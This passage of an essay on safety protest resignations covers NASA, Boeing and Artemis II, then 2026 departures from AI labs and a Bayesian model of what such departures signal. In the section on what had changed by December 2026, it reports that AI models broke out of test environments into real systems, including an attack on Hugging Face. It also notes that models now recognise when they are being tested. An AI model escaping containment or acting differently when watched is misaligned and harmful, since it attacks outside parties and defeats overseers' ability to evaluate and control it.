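He said this after 346 people had died, and engineers may be surer in hindsight than they would have been at the time. The FAA might also have ignored a resignation, since it let the airplane keep flying after the Lion Air crash despite Jacobsen's warnings. But a regulator can withhold approval from an unfinished design much more easily than it can ground a fleet that airlines have already bought. A protest resignation in 2016 that named MCAS and its single sensor would likely have forced Boeing to change the system.

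Curtis Ewbank and Randy Mumaw left in 2015, too early to disclose the reliance on a single sensor even if they had spoken out. One engineer's threat to quit was also unlikely to work, since Boeing had already refused the cross-check on sensor readings that Ewbank and several senior colleagues wanted.

| Moment | Quiet exit | Protest resignation | Joint resignation | Threat by one engineer | Same facts taken outside, without resigning |
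|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiokol, second half of 1985 | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Possible |
| Night before Challenger | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Possible | Possible |
| Columbia's flight | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Possible |
| 737 MAX design years | Unlikely | Likely, if it named MCAS | Likely, if it named MCAS | Unlikely | Likely |

"Outside" here means senior NASA officials, the FAA, Congress or the press, as opposed to the engineer's own managers and people who already shared the engineer's view. The last column has the same grades as the protest resignation column because in all four cases the facts would have had the most influence on the outcome. Quitting adds credibility, since few people give up a job over a danger they don't believe in, and it attracts reporters. But it also removes the engineer from the organization, which may roughly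 cancel out those benefits.

### Bryan O'Connor and the move to Houston

Some people at NASA did quit over safety, and their experience helps to check these guesses. The best-documented case is Bryan O'Connor, a former test pilot who flew on the shuttle twice and then directed the shuttle program from NASA headquarters in Washington. NASA had moved control of the program there from the Johnson Space Center in Houston after the Challenger disaster. The presidential commission had found that managers at the field centers felt more accountable to their own center than to the program, and that the Marshall center had failed to pass on safety information.

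Daniel Goldin, NASA's administrator from 1992, wanted headquarters to set strategy and leave operations to the centers, so he decided to return control to Houston. O'Connor objected that this would restore the flawed structure NASA had before Challenger. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, Goldin gave him several opportunities to make his case and then went ahead, and O'Connor felt he had to resign.

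At first he did not give his reasons publicly. In a short February 1996 statement quoted by Deseret News, he said he was leaving to pursue other interests and that the transition let him go "without causing a significant disruption". His quiet exit became a protest resignation a few weeks later, when he called the move "a black-and-white issue" in the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Shuttle Chief Sees Flight Safety Put in Jeopardy*. He had accepted deep cuts in the shuttle's workforce and endorsed a plan to hand many daily operations to a single contractor. "I could live with that stuff," he said. "But not this one."

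NASA's spokesman answered that the problems of the Challenger era were no longer relevant and that other senior managers had endorsed the plan after hearing O'Connor's concerns. A House subcommittee planned to question Goldin at a budget hearing that month. Albert Wheelon, who had served on the Challenger commission, wondered whether NASA was "heading back into the swamp". Experts told the newspaper that no one at the agency had ever resigned so publicly over safety.

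The move went ahead anyway. Johnson had become the lead center in February, and the number of civil servants working on the shuttle at headquarters fell from 62 in 1995 to 12 in 2002. O'Connor's resignation drew press coverage and some attention in Congress, but nothing suggests it altered the decision. This is roughly what the test predicts. Goldin had the power to change course, but he had already heard O'Connor's arguments in person, so he learned nothing new from the resignation. It also did Goldin little harm, because O'Connor had announced it in very gentle terms and the reorganization was already under way by the time he spoke up.

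Staying might have achieved no more than quitting. In 1994 NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, dismissed claims that budget cuts would endanger the shuttle as "a bunch of crap." In August 1995 José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton to protest against cuts in the checks that government engineers made on contractors' work. He called the cuts the biggest threat to a crew's safety since Challenger. Three months later, NASA awarded the contract he feared.

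O'Connor feared that rivalry between centers would again keep safety information from the people who needed it, and it is harder to say whether he was right. In 2003, the requests for pictures of Columbia mostly failed inside Johnson itself. A strong shuttle office in Washington might still have given Rocha somewhere else to turn.

O'Connor's protest resignation did not end his career, although a former astronaut and program director could expect to find new work more easily than a specialist in booster joints. SpaceNews reported that he became an aerospace consultant and then director of engineering at a consulting firm. In 2002 he returned to NASA as head of safety, and he held that post when Columbia was lost. Since the reforms of 1986, the centers had kept their own safety organizations, and the headquarters safety office lacked the direct authority over them that the Challenger commission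 had recommended. *NASA Safety Chief Follows Space Shuttles Into Retirement* reports that he stayed until the shuttle program ended and that NASA officials credited him with a prominent role in recovering from both disasters.

Roy Bridges, the director of the Kennedy center, threatened to resign unless NASA reversed the cuts to his staff, particularly those who worked on safety. In early 2000 NASA stopped shrinking its workforce and announced several hundred new hires. The accident board attributed this to internal and external studies that found the remaining staff overworked, and did not mention the threat as a cause. The cuts at Kennedy ended but were not reversed. The center had 1,373 civil servants on the shuttle in 1993, 613 in 1999 and 615 in 2002.

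### The safety panel's joint resignation

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, so that outsiders would advise NASA's administrator on safety. In May 1995 the panel warned that treating the shuttle as a mature vehicle "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps", but NASA treated it as one anyway. Investigators of the Columbia accident looked back at this warning in August 2003 and called the panel independent but often not very influential.

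On 22 September 2003, all nine members of NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel and both of its consultants resigned. Their reasons differed somewhat. One told The New York Times that resigning was the "honorable thing" to do because it gave the administrator, Sean O'Keefe, a freer hand to rebuild the panel. Others complained that NASA had not taken their concerns seriously, according to *NASA safety panel members resign* (2003). The chair, Shirley McCarty, was more courteous. NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel members resign* (2003) quotes her letter to O'Keefe, in which she wrote that the resignations would give him and Congress "the freedom to revitalize the Panel and reshape its charter and mission". Another member, Art Zygielbaum, said that NASA was doing little to correct safety flaws in the operation of the International Space Station.

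NASA then rebuilt the panel. A new charter replaced the one from May 2003, and NASA provided for four full meetings a year, a budget of $555,000 and the equivalent of three full-time staff. The panel still exists. But the resignations were only partly responsible for the change. Earlier that month, a Senate report had recommended remaking the panel, the head of the Columbia inquiry had told Congress that it might need new members, and NASA said it had already begun to review the charter. The resignations made an expected reform easier, because O'Keefe did not have to dismiss anybody.

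The resignations also came almost eight months after Columbia's crew died. A joint resignation in 1995, just after the warning about complacency, would have better tested what resigning can achieve. Some members of Congress already doubted that the single-contractor plan was safe, and the resignation of the whole panel would have given them a reason to delay it. That might have slowed the cuts, but it probably would not have prevented the loss of Columbia eight years later, which would have required many further changes.

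In October 2003, a dozen former members, including three who had just resigned, issued a harsher statement. *Former ASAP members criticize shuttle funding* (2003) reports their claim that NASA had dismissed members who argued with it about shuttle safety, or forced them to resign. If this is accurate, NASA had used exit to remove voice, much as Hirschman's lazy monopoly lets its most demanding critics leave. Resigning in protest puts little pressure on managers who would be glad to lose the critic.

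### What the Boeing departures achieved

None of the known departures from Boeing changed the MAX before it crashed. Boeing kept the design Ewbank objected to after he left in 2015, and it kept the production line running after Ed Pierson retired in 2018. Both men's accounts later helped shape the 2020 whistleblower law, but Ewbank was working for Boeing again when he gave his, so his first departure contributed little.

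The clearest correction of a technical fault at Boeing came from Martin Bickeboeller, who stayed at the company. He could point the FAA to specific parts and requirements because he still worked with them. This is only one case, though, and he did not think the correction lasted.

Reform after the crashes was slow despite this testimony. The FAA's expert panel, commissioned by Congress, did not publish its criticisms until February 2024, a month after the blowout on a 737. Boeing then had until late May to prepare a plan. One of the experts, Javier de Luis, had lost his sister in the Ethiopian crash. When a Boeing executive said the company's leaders had now "got it", de Luis told the Senate that he would have expected them to get it five years earlier (Versprille, 2024, *Boeing's mid-air blowout no surprise considering company's safety culture*).

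### Charles Camarda and the Artemis II heat shield

In 2026 Charles Camarda, a former NASA engineer and astronaut, tried from outside the agency to stop Artemis II, NASA's planned flight of four people around the Moon. He objected to the heat shield of Orion, the capsule that would carry them. Camarda had worked at NASA as a research scientist for two decades before he became an astronaut, and he flew on the first shuttle mission after the Columbia accident.

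Large pieces of the heat shield's charred surface broke off during re-entry on Artemis I, an earlier flight without a crew, in 2022. NASA concluded that gas had built up inside the shield material, which was less porous than intended, and cracked it. Replacing the shield on the next capsule would have caused a long delay. NASA kept it and changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere instead, which cut the shield's exposure to high temperatures from 20 minutes to 13, according to *Artemisa II* (Marín, 2026).

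Camarda (2026), in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, recounts that in June 2023 NASA refused to let him form an outside team to study the problem. His public criticism eventually led Jared Isaacman, the new administrator, to invite him to headquarters on 8 January 2026 to meet the engineers responsible, with two reporters present. Camarda had one day to read technical documents closed to the public. He persuaded the engineers to show Isaacman a figure of cracking in a 2019 test, which he said they had not planned to present. But Isaacman opened the meeting by announcing that the decision to fly was final, and Camarda was not allowed to present his own case.

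Ars Technica's account, quoted in Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions*, is more favorable to Isaacman. It says he reviewed the data before accepting the decision and hoped access to the same experts would ease the critics' concerns. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut at the meeting, had taken part in NASA's review and considered the risk acceptable. Camarda disagreed and kept warning that the new trajectory amounted to "playing Russian roulette" (Fortune, 2026).

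As a former employee, Camarda could speak freely. He wrote that Dan Rasky, a heat-shield specialist who shared his concerns, would appear on television only after retiring from NASA at the end of 2025. But because Camarda had left, he had only a day with the data that an engineer inside the program would have had for years.

Artemis II splashed down safely in the Pacific on 10 April 2026. In October, NASA (2026) announced that further analysis had confirmed the heat shield performed as expected. Engineers counted nine spots where charred material had come off, compared with 103 on Artemis I, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026).

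This result counts clearly against Camarda on one point. He had argued that changing the trajectory would do little, because 40 to 45 percent of the medium and large pieces lost on Artemis I had come off during the first burst of heating. NASA's program manager, Howard Hu, had correctly predicted in National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* that there would be some loss, but less than before.

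The safe landing is much weaker evidence about whether NASA should have taken the risk. Ed Pope, a heat-shield engineer who also criticized the design, put the chance of failure between one in five and one in 50 in Scientific American's *NASA's Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*. He also expected the mission to succeed, because even a one-in-five chance of failure implies a safe return four times out of five. Suppose somebody had thought before the flight that the risk was equally likely to be one in five or one in 1,000. After the safe return, the probability they assign to the higher figure should fall only from 50 percent to about 44 percent. If the choice had been between one in 50 and one in 1,000, it should fall to 49.5 percent.

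The shuttle flew 24 missions before the Challenger accident and another 87 between its return to service and Columbia's last flight, but those safe landings did not show that the joint or the foam was harmless. The nine spots on Artemis II are better evidence than its safe landing because they show that the damage shrank when NASA acted on its theory of the cause, whereas the shuttle's leaks and foam strikes kept recurring. Camarda's broader complaint was that NASA had no method that could predict when pieces would break off. One good flight does not resolve that complaint, and NASA has upgraded the shield for Artemis III with more uniform blocks and more consistent permeability.

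### The case for more resignations, and the reply

The best case for quitting is that the dissenters achieved so little by staying. All of them lost the argument that mattered most. If speaking from inside had almost no chance of success, they would have given up almost nothing by leaving, and even a small chance that a resignation would make someone take their concerns seriously would have been worth taking.

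Some people were leaving anyway, but by going quietly they lost whatever influence their departures might have had. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists told the Los Angeles Times in 1996 that at least two other senior NASA managers had quit in recent years, reportedly over safety. Garcia had written that many people were leaving in protest. If all of them had explained their reasons together, Congress would have seen a pattern instead of one unhappy director, without anyone else having to resign. Regular protest resignations would also make the threat of quitting more believable, and a manager who expected one might think harder before overruling his engineers.

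NASA's experience, however, is a reason for caution about mass departures. The agency cut a quarter of its workforce in the 1990s through attrition, early retirement and buyouts. It ended the cuts after studies found that the remaining staff were overworked and that this could affect safety. If many engineers resigned on principle, the most careful would leave first, and the launch would still be scheduled.

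The main reply is that investigators depended on people who had stayed. Boisjoly could give the presidential commission his memos and activity reports up to January 1986 because he was still writing them. If Allan McDonald had resigned the night before the launch, he would probably not have been at the closed hearing to contradict Lawrence Mulloy. He also would not have led the redesign of the joint, and the redesigned joint never caused the loss of another shuttle.

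This reply has limits. Pierson testified to Congress after he retired, and investigators can obtain a former employee's old memos. When an engineer quits, an inquiry loses what she would have seen and written afterwards, so it loses the most when she quits early. Staying in order to be a good witness would also be a strange plan for an engineer who is trying to prevent the disaster. Testimony protects only later crews, and only as long as the organization remembers it. NASA put the shuttle program under headquarters because of the Challenger inquiry's findings, but moved it back to Houston ten years later.

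## What the aerospace record implies for departures from AI labs

Public resignations over safety have been more common at the leading AI labs than they were at NASA, Thiokol or Boeing. Lichtenberg (2026) recalls the best-known ones in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", and Jacob Coxon left the same company seven months later. AI researchers usually have less to lose by leaving than Roger Boisjoly did, so these resignations don't show that they are braver than he was.

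### What leaving an AI lab costs

An AI researcher who quits can usually do similar work for a rival. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) lists Leike as an Anthropic employee, among names copied from a staff letter in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, now works for Anthropic too. Several of the labs have large offices in or near San Francisco, so changing employers need not require moving. Specialized skills and one-employer towns, two of the obstacles that aerospace engineers faced, therefore hardly apply to AI researchers.

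Unvested equity is the closest equivalent to the pension penalty. Suppose a researcher joins a lab and receives shares worth $1.6 million, which vest evenly over four years, except that she gets nothing if she leaves in the first six months. If she quits after four months, she forfeits everything, but she would still lose $1.4 million if she waited until six months. Leaving two months early therefore costs her $200,000. After the first six months, she can leave just after a vesting date and lose very little that she has already worked for. An engineer with a traditional pension had no such dates to wait for in mid-career.

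Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 made leaving easier for employees whose shares have mostly vested and harder for recent hires with large grants. Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges it. Once the company has listed, and after a waiting period that often lasts about six months, they can sell vested shares to anyone. A researcher with several years' service can then much more easily afford to leave and risk annoying future employers. But unvested shares now have a public market price, and if the company granted them when it was worth much less, she may lose a lot of money by leaving early.

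Departures from Anthropic in 2027 will be hard to interpret for the same reason. Many people may have waited to leave until they could sell their shares. If dozens leave in the same month, an outsider could mistake departures timed around a share sale for a protest.

Contracts have also kept former employees quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and that anyone who refused could lose their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that April, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's vested shares, and it released most former employees from the promise. While the terms were in force, leaving OpenAI quietly was very weak evidence that someone had been content there, because employees risked losing their shares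 if they did not promise silence.

Few good public figures exist on turnover at AI labs, so it is hard to tell whether a list of famous resignations reflects an unusual rate of departure. Five resignations in three years would be more notable at a company that loses 5 percent of its staff annually than at one that loses 25 percent. An ordinary departure is also weaker evidence of trouble when people change jobs easily, because higher pay or a more interesting project is often enough to explain it.

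### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, 27, announced on the social network X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability, and he used "self-improving" to mean that AI would increasingly build its own successors.

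He did not accept the usual justification for staying. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, whereas Anthropic's staff understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake, and that private companies should not make such decisions alone. He also left the AI industry altogether.

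The next day, Coxon described what he had given up in an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He had worked at Anthropic for four months, and employees' shares begin to vest after six, so he left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. If he had stayed for two more months, his first shares would have vested shortly before the company listed. According to the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, critics say he worked there for only six weeks, which would mean he was further from vesting and had seen even less of the company.

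Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, so he could have profited by damaging its competitor. But he accused both companies and suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable, which would presumably have lowered OpenAI's value too. By leaving the industry he also gave up the high salary another lab would probably have paid him, which may have been his largest sacrifice.

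He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. He worried that in the future, people under pressure to race would have to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He mentioned that models now routinely recognize when somebody is testing them, which makes the tests harder to trust. He also thought that fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive and made it easier to justify pushing ahead. According to Gizmodo, he acknowledged that he was not revealing any secrets about what the industry's leaders believed.

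Coxon differed in this respect from most of the aerospace dissenters. Boisjoly and Rodney Rocha each argued about a particular part that somebody could inspect, while Coxon objected to the whole enterprise, for reasons his employer had largely stated itself.

### Colleagues, audience and politicians

Several of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research into making AI systems do what people intend, known as alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees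 tended to be more concerned. Joe Benton, a third safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Rocha had no such support during Columbia's flight. In Bocchiaro and Zimbardo's experiment, too, news of an absent student's refusal barely affected the next student. But Coxon's colleagues knew him or at least his work, and they replied to a message that the public was already reading. Some had also taken a position beforehand, including Hubinger, who had signed the July letter, so Coxon gave him an occasion to express a view he already held.

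Lichtenberg reports that Coxon's resignation post drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about 1 million for Sharma's. By 13 September, paddo counted 169 million views for Coxon's post, about 28 times Leike's total. Yet Leike had the more senior position and made a more specific complaint about how his employer treated safety.

Lichtenberg suggests that the public had become more receptive. Opposition to data centers, the large computing sites that AI requires, had become a majority view early in 2026, after Leike's post and at about the time of Sharma's. He also describes cascades, in which people repeat a claim partly because they have seen many others repeat it. Cascades can spread both true and false warnings, so 100 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right. paddo gives more weight to the replies from inside Anthropic, in which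 several employees confirmed Coxon's claim. Both explanations are plausible, and no experiment can separate them.

Coxon had evidently planned the announcement. According to paddo, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive minutes before his first post. Anyone who combines exit with voice wants to be heard, though some critics saw the timing as a sign of a campaign. Bryan O'Connor, by contrast, did not give his reasons until weeks after he had left NASA.

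Politicians responded within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of Parliament proposed a ban on developing models that are out of control. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* reports that Sanders had proposed legislation against superintelligent models before Coxon resigned, so he should not be counted as someone the resignation persuaded.

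### The staff letter of July 2026

Six weeks before he resigned, Coxon had tried collective voice by signing *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that employees of the leading labs published on 28 July. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down now.

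Published counts of the signatories differ because people kept signing. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the first-day count. A copy of the list shows that 867 of those signatories gave their names and 267 did not. Of the 1,134, Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. A day later Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 on 2 August.

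Signing carried little risk for most employees who signed, because their bosses signed too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was on the list, as were the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Fewer than a quarter of signers withheld their names, compared with more than half in NASA's Voyager Declaration, which protested against the signers' own leaders. The letter is good evidence that worry was widespread among staff and reached the top of the companies, but poor evidence of dissent within them, because most employees who signed were not challenging their bosses.

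A joint letter makes it harder to stay silent in the hope that someone else will speak, since anyone could see that more than a thousand people already had. The signatories also kept their access to the models. But they threatened nothing, so the government was free to ignore them. By contrast, the Boeing engineers' strike in 2000 stopped work, which gave the company a reason to settle.

### What had changed by December 2026

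Anthropic changed its policy within days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that the labs must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He committed the company to admitting "embedded evaluators", outsiders with nearly the access of an employee, who would check whether it kept its safety promises and report incidents. He also wanted coordination among companies in democratic countries, and later with authoritarian governments. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favorably, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. The next day, paddo reports, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

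On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page accord at the White House. Basu (2026) describes it as industry self-regulation in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord provides for outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", but no court will enforce it. In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He also welcomed White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and proposed five principles for a federal law.

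It is tempting to credit Coxon with all this because it came after him, but much of it was already under way:

- In May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported.
- In June Amodei called for binding rules modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration.
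- By late July Altman was already talking about a need to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).
- In early August the large AI companies and the government agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing new models, which Nolan (2026) covered at the time.
- On 7 September, the day before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the world was unprepared and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily.

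A shared cause explains the whole sequence better than one resignation does. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) recounts that in July OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems. In one case, a group of OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Amodei said he changed his mind because of this incident and the speed at which AI had begun to improve AI. He did not include Coxon among his reasons. He might have had reasons not to credit a critic who had just resigned, but a plan of that kind probably took more than four days to prepare.

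Coxon may have affected the timing and the tone. After his post, a chief executive who said nothing about slowing down would have looked evasive, and the colleagues who replied to him publicly stated their views in blunter words than the July letter contained. Someone in government who had ignored the letter may have noticed the post. There is no direct evidence for these effects, and they would be smaller than a change of policy.

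He also did not get what he wanted. Amodei wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting, and in November that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable. Nolan reports that OpenAI had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August, and nothing suggests that the resignation interrupted it. Two critics thought Anthropic's own changes were too small. Karpf objected to letting an industry police itself, especially on a plan from the company then winning the race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported several of Amodei's legal proposals but considered even the best practice in the industry woefully inadequate.

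The outcome is close to what one would expect from Bryan O'Connor's case. The people who could change course had already heard Coxon's argument, and many accepted it. They could learn nothing new from his resignation, though it could make inaction more embarrassing for them.

### Why some stay and others leave

Those who stay mostly argue that somebody worse would take their place. Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Amodei argues more hopefully that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, and that a careful company can draw others into what he calls a race to the top. He asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says this almost always makes those companies more interested in the practice.

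Hirschman thought managers learned very little from silent exit, and Amodei is asking people to give a reason when they leave. This works only where employers compete for the same people, so it could never have worked for a Thiokol engineer with one or two possible employers. Where it does work, a move between labs can be a useful form of dissent even if the person never speaks to a reporter. Leike's career since 2024 may be an example, although he could have had several reasons for choosing Anthropic.

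Mowshowitz replies that a company that leads to set an example also makes its competitors move faster. Amodei concedes a tension, since being ahead "also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition depends on a belief rather than an event, so an outsider can't tell when it is met, and an employee who relies on it risks falling into James Thomson's effectiveness trap.

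The people who left don't all give the same reason either. Hinton wanted to speak without embarrassing his employer. Leike objected to OpenAI's priorities in particular, while Coxon rejected the reasoning that keeps the whole industry going. Coxon also urged colleagues who stayed to think about using "this moment to call for different conditions", so even he didn't see resignation as the only honorable choice.

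A person's role may explain part of the difference. A safety researcher such as Hubinger can say, as Boisjoly could about the booster joint, that he is working to fix the problem he fears. But a pretraining researcher makes models more capable, so if he believes capability is the danger, he adds to it by working and reduces it slightly by leaving. In the earlier model, he bears a guilt cost just for working there. Leike and Sharma worked on safety and left anyway, so a person's role at most affects how likely he is to leave.

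Extinction is also the clearest example of Hirschman's public evil, so his argument that growing danger can keep people in their jobs may apply here. Hubinger puts the risk above 10 percent and has stayed in his job. If Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, the industry's leaders may be the most worried people in it. Resignations would then be a poor measure of how worried insiders are.

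### How far a departure should change an outsider's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, helps show how strongly a departure suggests a safety problem. *Every number in this example is invented.* Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a lab has a serious undisclosed safety problem. Out of 1,000 such labs, she would expect 200 to have a problem and 800 not to.

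First, consider the case where a particular researcher leaves without much explanation. Assume the chance of this in a year is 25 percent if the lab has a problem and 15 percent if it doesn't, because people change jobs for many reasons. Such a departure would then happen at 50 of the 200 troubled labs and 120 of the 800 sound ones. Of those 170 labs, 50 have a problem, or about 29 percent.

Next, suppose she gives up a large sum to resign in public protest. This is a costly signal, an act that someone without the stated belief would be unlikely to take. Assume the chance that she does this is 2 percent at a lab with a problem and 0.2 percent at a lab without one. On average, she then leaves four of the troubled labs and 1.6 of the sound ones, so the chance that a lab she leaves this way has a problem is 4 out of 5.6, or about 71 percent.

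Finally, suppose the observer watches 30 researchers and none resigns in protest. Each had a 0.5 percent chance of doing so if the lab had a problem, and almost no chance otherwise. The chance that none of the 30 resigns in protest despite a problem is 0.995 to the 30th power, or about 86 percent. About 172 of the 200 troubled labs and all 800 sound ones would therefore have no protest resignations, so about 18 percent of the labs without one (172 of 972) are troubled.

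| What the observer learns | Chance if there is a problem | Chance if there is none | Estimate, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary departure | 25% | 15% | 29% |
| One costly public departure | 2% | 0.2% | 71% |
| No protest resignation among 30 people | 86% | Almost 100% | 18% |

The asymmetry comes from how rare protest resignations are. The main lesson of the aerospace record is that if hardly anyone resigns even when something is wrong, the absence of resignations is almost no comfort. Before Challenger was lost, an outsider who assumed Thiokol's engineers were content because they were all still at work would have been badly mistaken. The same applies to AI labs. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models attacked outside systems. A count of protest resignations would not have revealed those warnings.

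The conclusion holds under fairly large changes in the numbers. If each of the 30 would resign with a probability of 2 percent given a problem and 0.2 percent without one, their silence lowers the estimate to about 13 percent. The figure for the costly departure is more sensitive to the assumptions, because it depends on a protest being ten times as likely with a problem as without one. If a protest were only twice as likely, the estimate would rise to 33 percent instead of 71.

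The 71 percent also applies only to a researcher whom the observer had in mind beforehand, whereas newspapers report whoever resigns. If each of a lab's 2,000 employees has a 0.2 percent chance of resigning in protest in a given year even when nothing is wrong, the lab can expect about four such resignations a year, and the chance of at least one is 98 percent. Learning that *somebody* has resigned in protest would then leave the estimate barely above 20 percent. The observer would need to know how many people resigned and how many could have.

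Departures are not independent of each other either. Two unconnected costly resignations would raise the estimate to about 96 percent, but the second adds little if that researcher left because the first one did, or because both had read the same alarming report. The same problem applies to people who stay. If thirty people all trust one senior colleague's judgment, they may amount to a single observation, in which case their staying lowers the estimate only from 20 to 19.9 percent.

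Leaving a job at personal sacrifice mainly shows what a person believes, and the belief may be wrong. Charles Camarda was evidently sincere about the Artemis II heat shield, but one of his main predictions failed. Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but hardly evidence of an undisclosed problem at Anthropic, since he said he had not seen the company compromise safety. His resignation also adds one informed opinion to many already public on the separate question of whether advanced AI is likely to kill people. Anthropic itself warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a draft prospectus that leaked that month, according to Basu.

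### Questions to ask about a departure

Six questions help an outsider to judge what a particular departure is worth.

A departing researcher's role matters because she can speak with more authority about her own work than about other people's. Coxon trained models, so he was well placed to judge how quickly they were improving, but less so to judge Anthropic's oversight, which was the job of colleagues such as Hubinger and Marks.

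**What could the person see?** Job title and total time in the industry are poor guides to this. An engineer who has read the test results for ten years knows things that a new vice president does not. Coxon spent three years at two labs, but only four months of that at Anthropic. When the access ended also matters, because a former employee's knowledge of a fast-changing company soon goes out of date.

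**What did the person give up, and what did they keep or gain?** Losses include unvested shares, future salary and friends at work. Gains such as a better job, a book contract or fame also count. Someone who leaves the week after a large block of shares vests has sacrificed less than someone who leaves the week before. A large sacrifice supports the person's sincerity but not the accuracy of the warning.

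An outsider should raise her estimate of a hidden problem mainly when a leaver names a model, a test, a decision or a date. A regulator who hears "Do not launch below 53 degrees" knows what to check, and later evidence can show that the warning was wrong. "The companies are racing" may be true, but it is too vague to check or disprove. Leavers may have legal reasons to be vague, so it helps to know whether an exit agreement binds them.

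**Who corroborates it, and from what knowledge?** Confirmation from people who still work for the company is unusually valuable because they risk more than outsiders do. Two colleagues who saw different documents also provide better evidence than five who repeat the same rumor. Hubinger, Marks and Benton confirmed that people at Anthropic fear for humanity and have no full solution, but they did not confirm any breach of the company's rules.

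A resignation from an AI lab is easier to assess when there is a record of what the person said inside the company first. Memos from before the departure are hard to invent afterwards, and managers' answers to them can reveal more than the resignation does. Curtis Ewbank left Boeing after managers had repeatedly refused the same safety proposal, so investigators had a specific dispute to examine. Coxon had signed the July letter, but news reports of his resignation say little about what he had argued in meetings at Anthropic. If someone never raised the objection internally, the reason matters, because they may have been careless or new, or may have seen what happened to the last person who tried.
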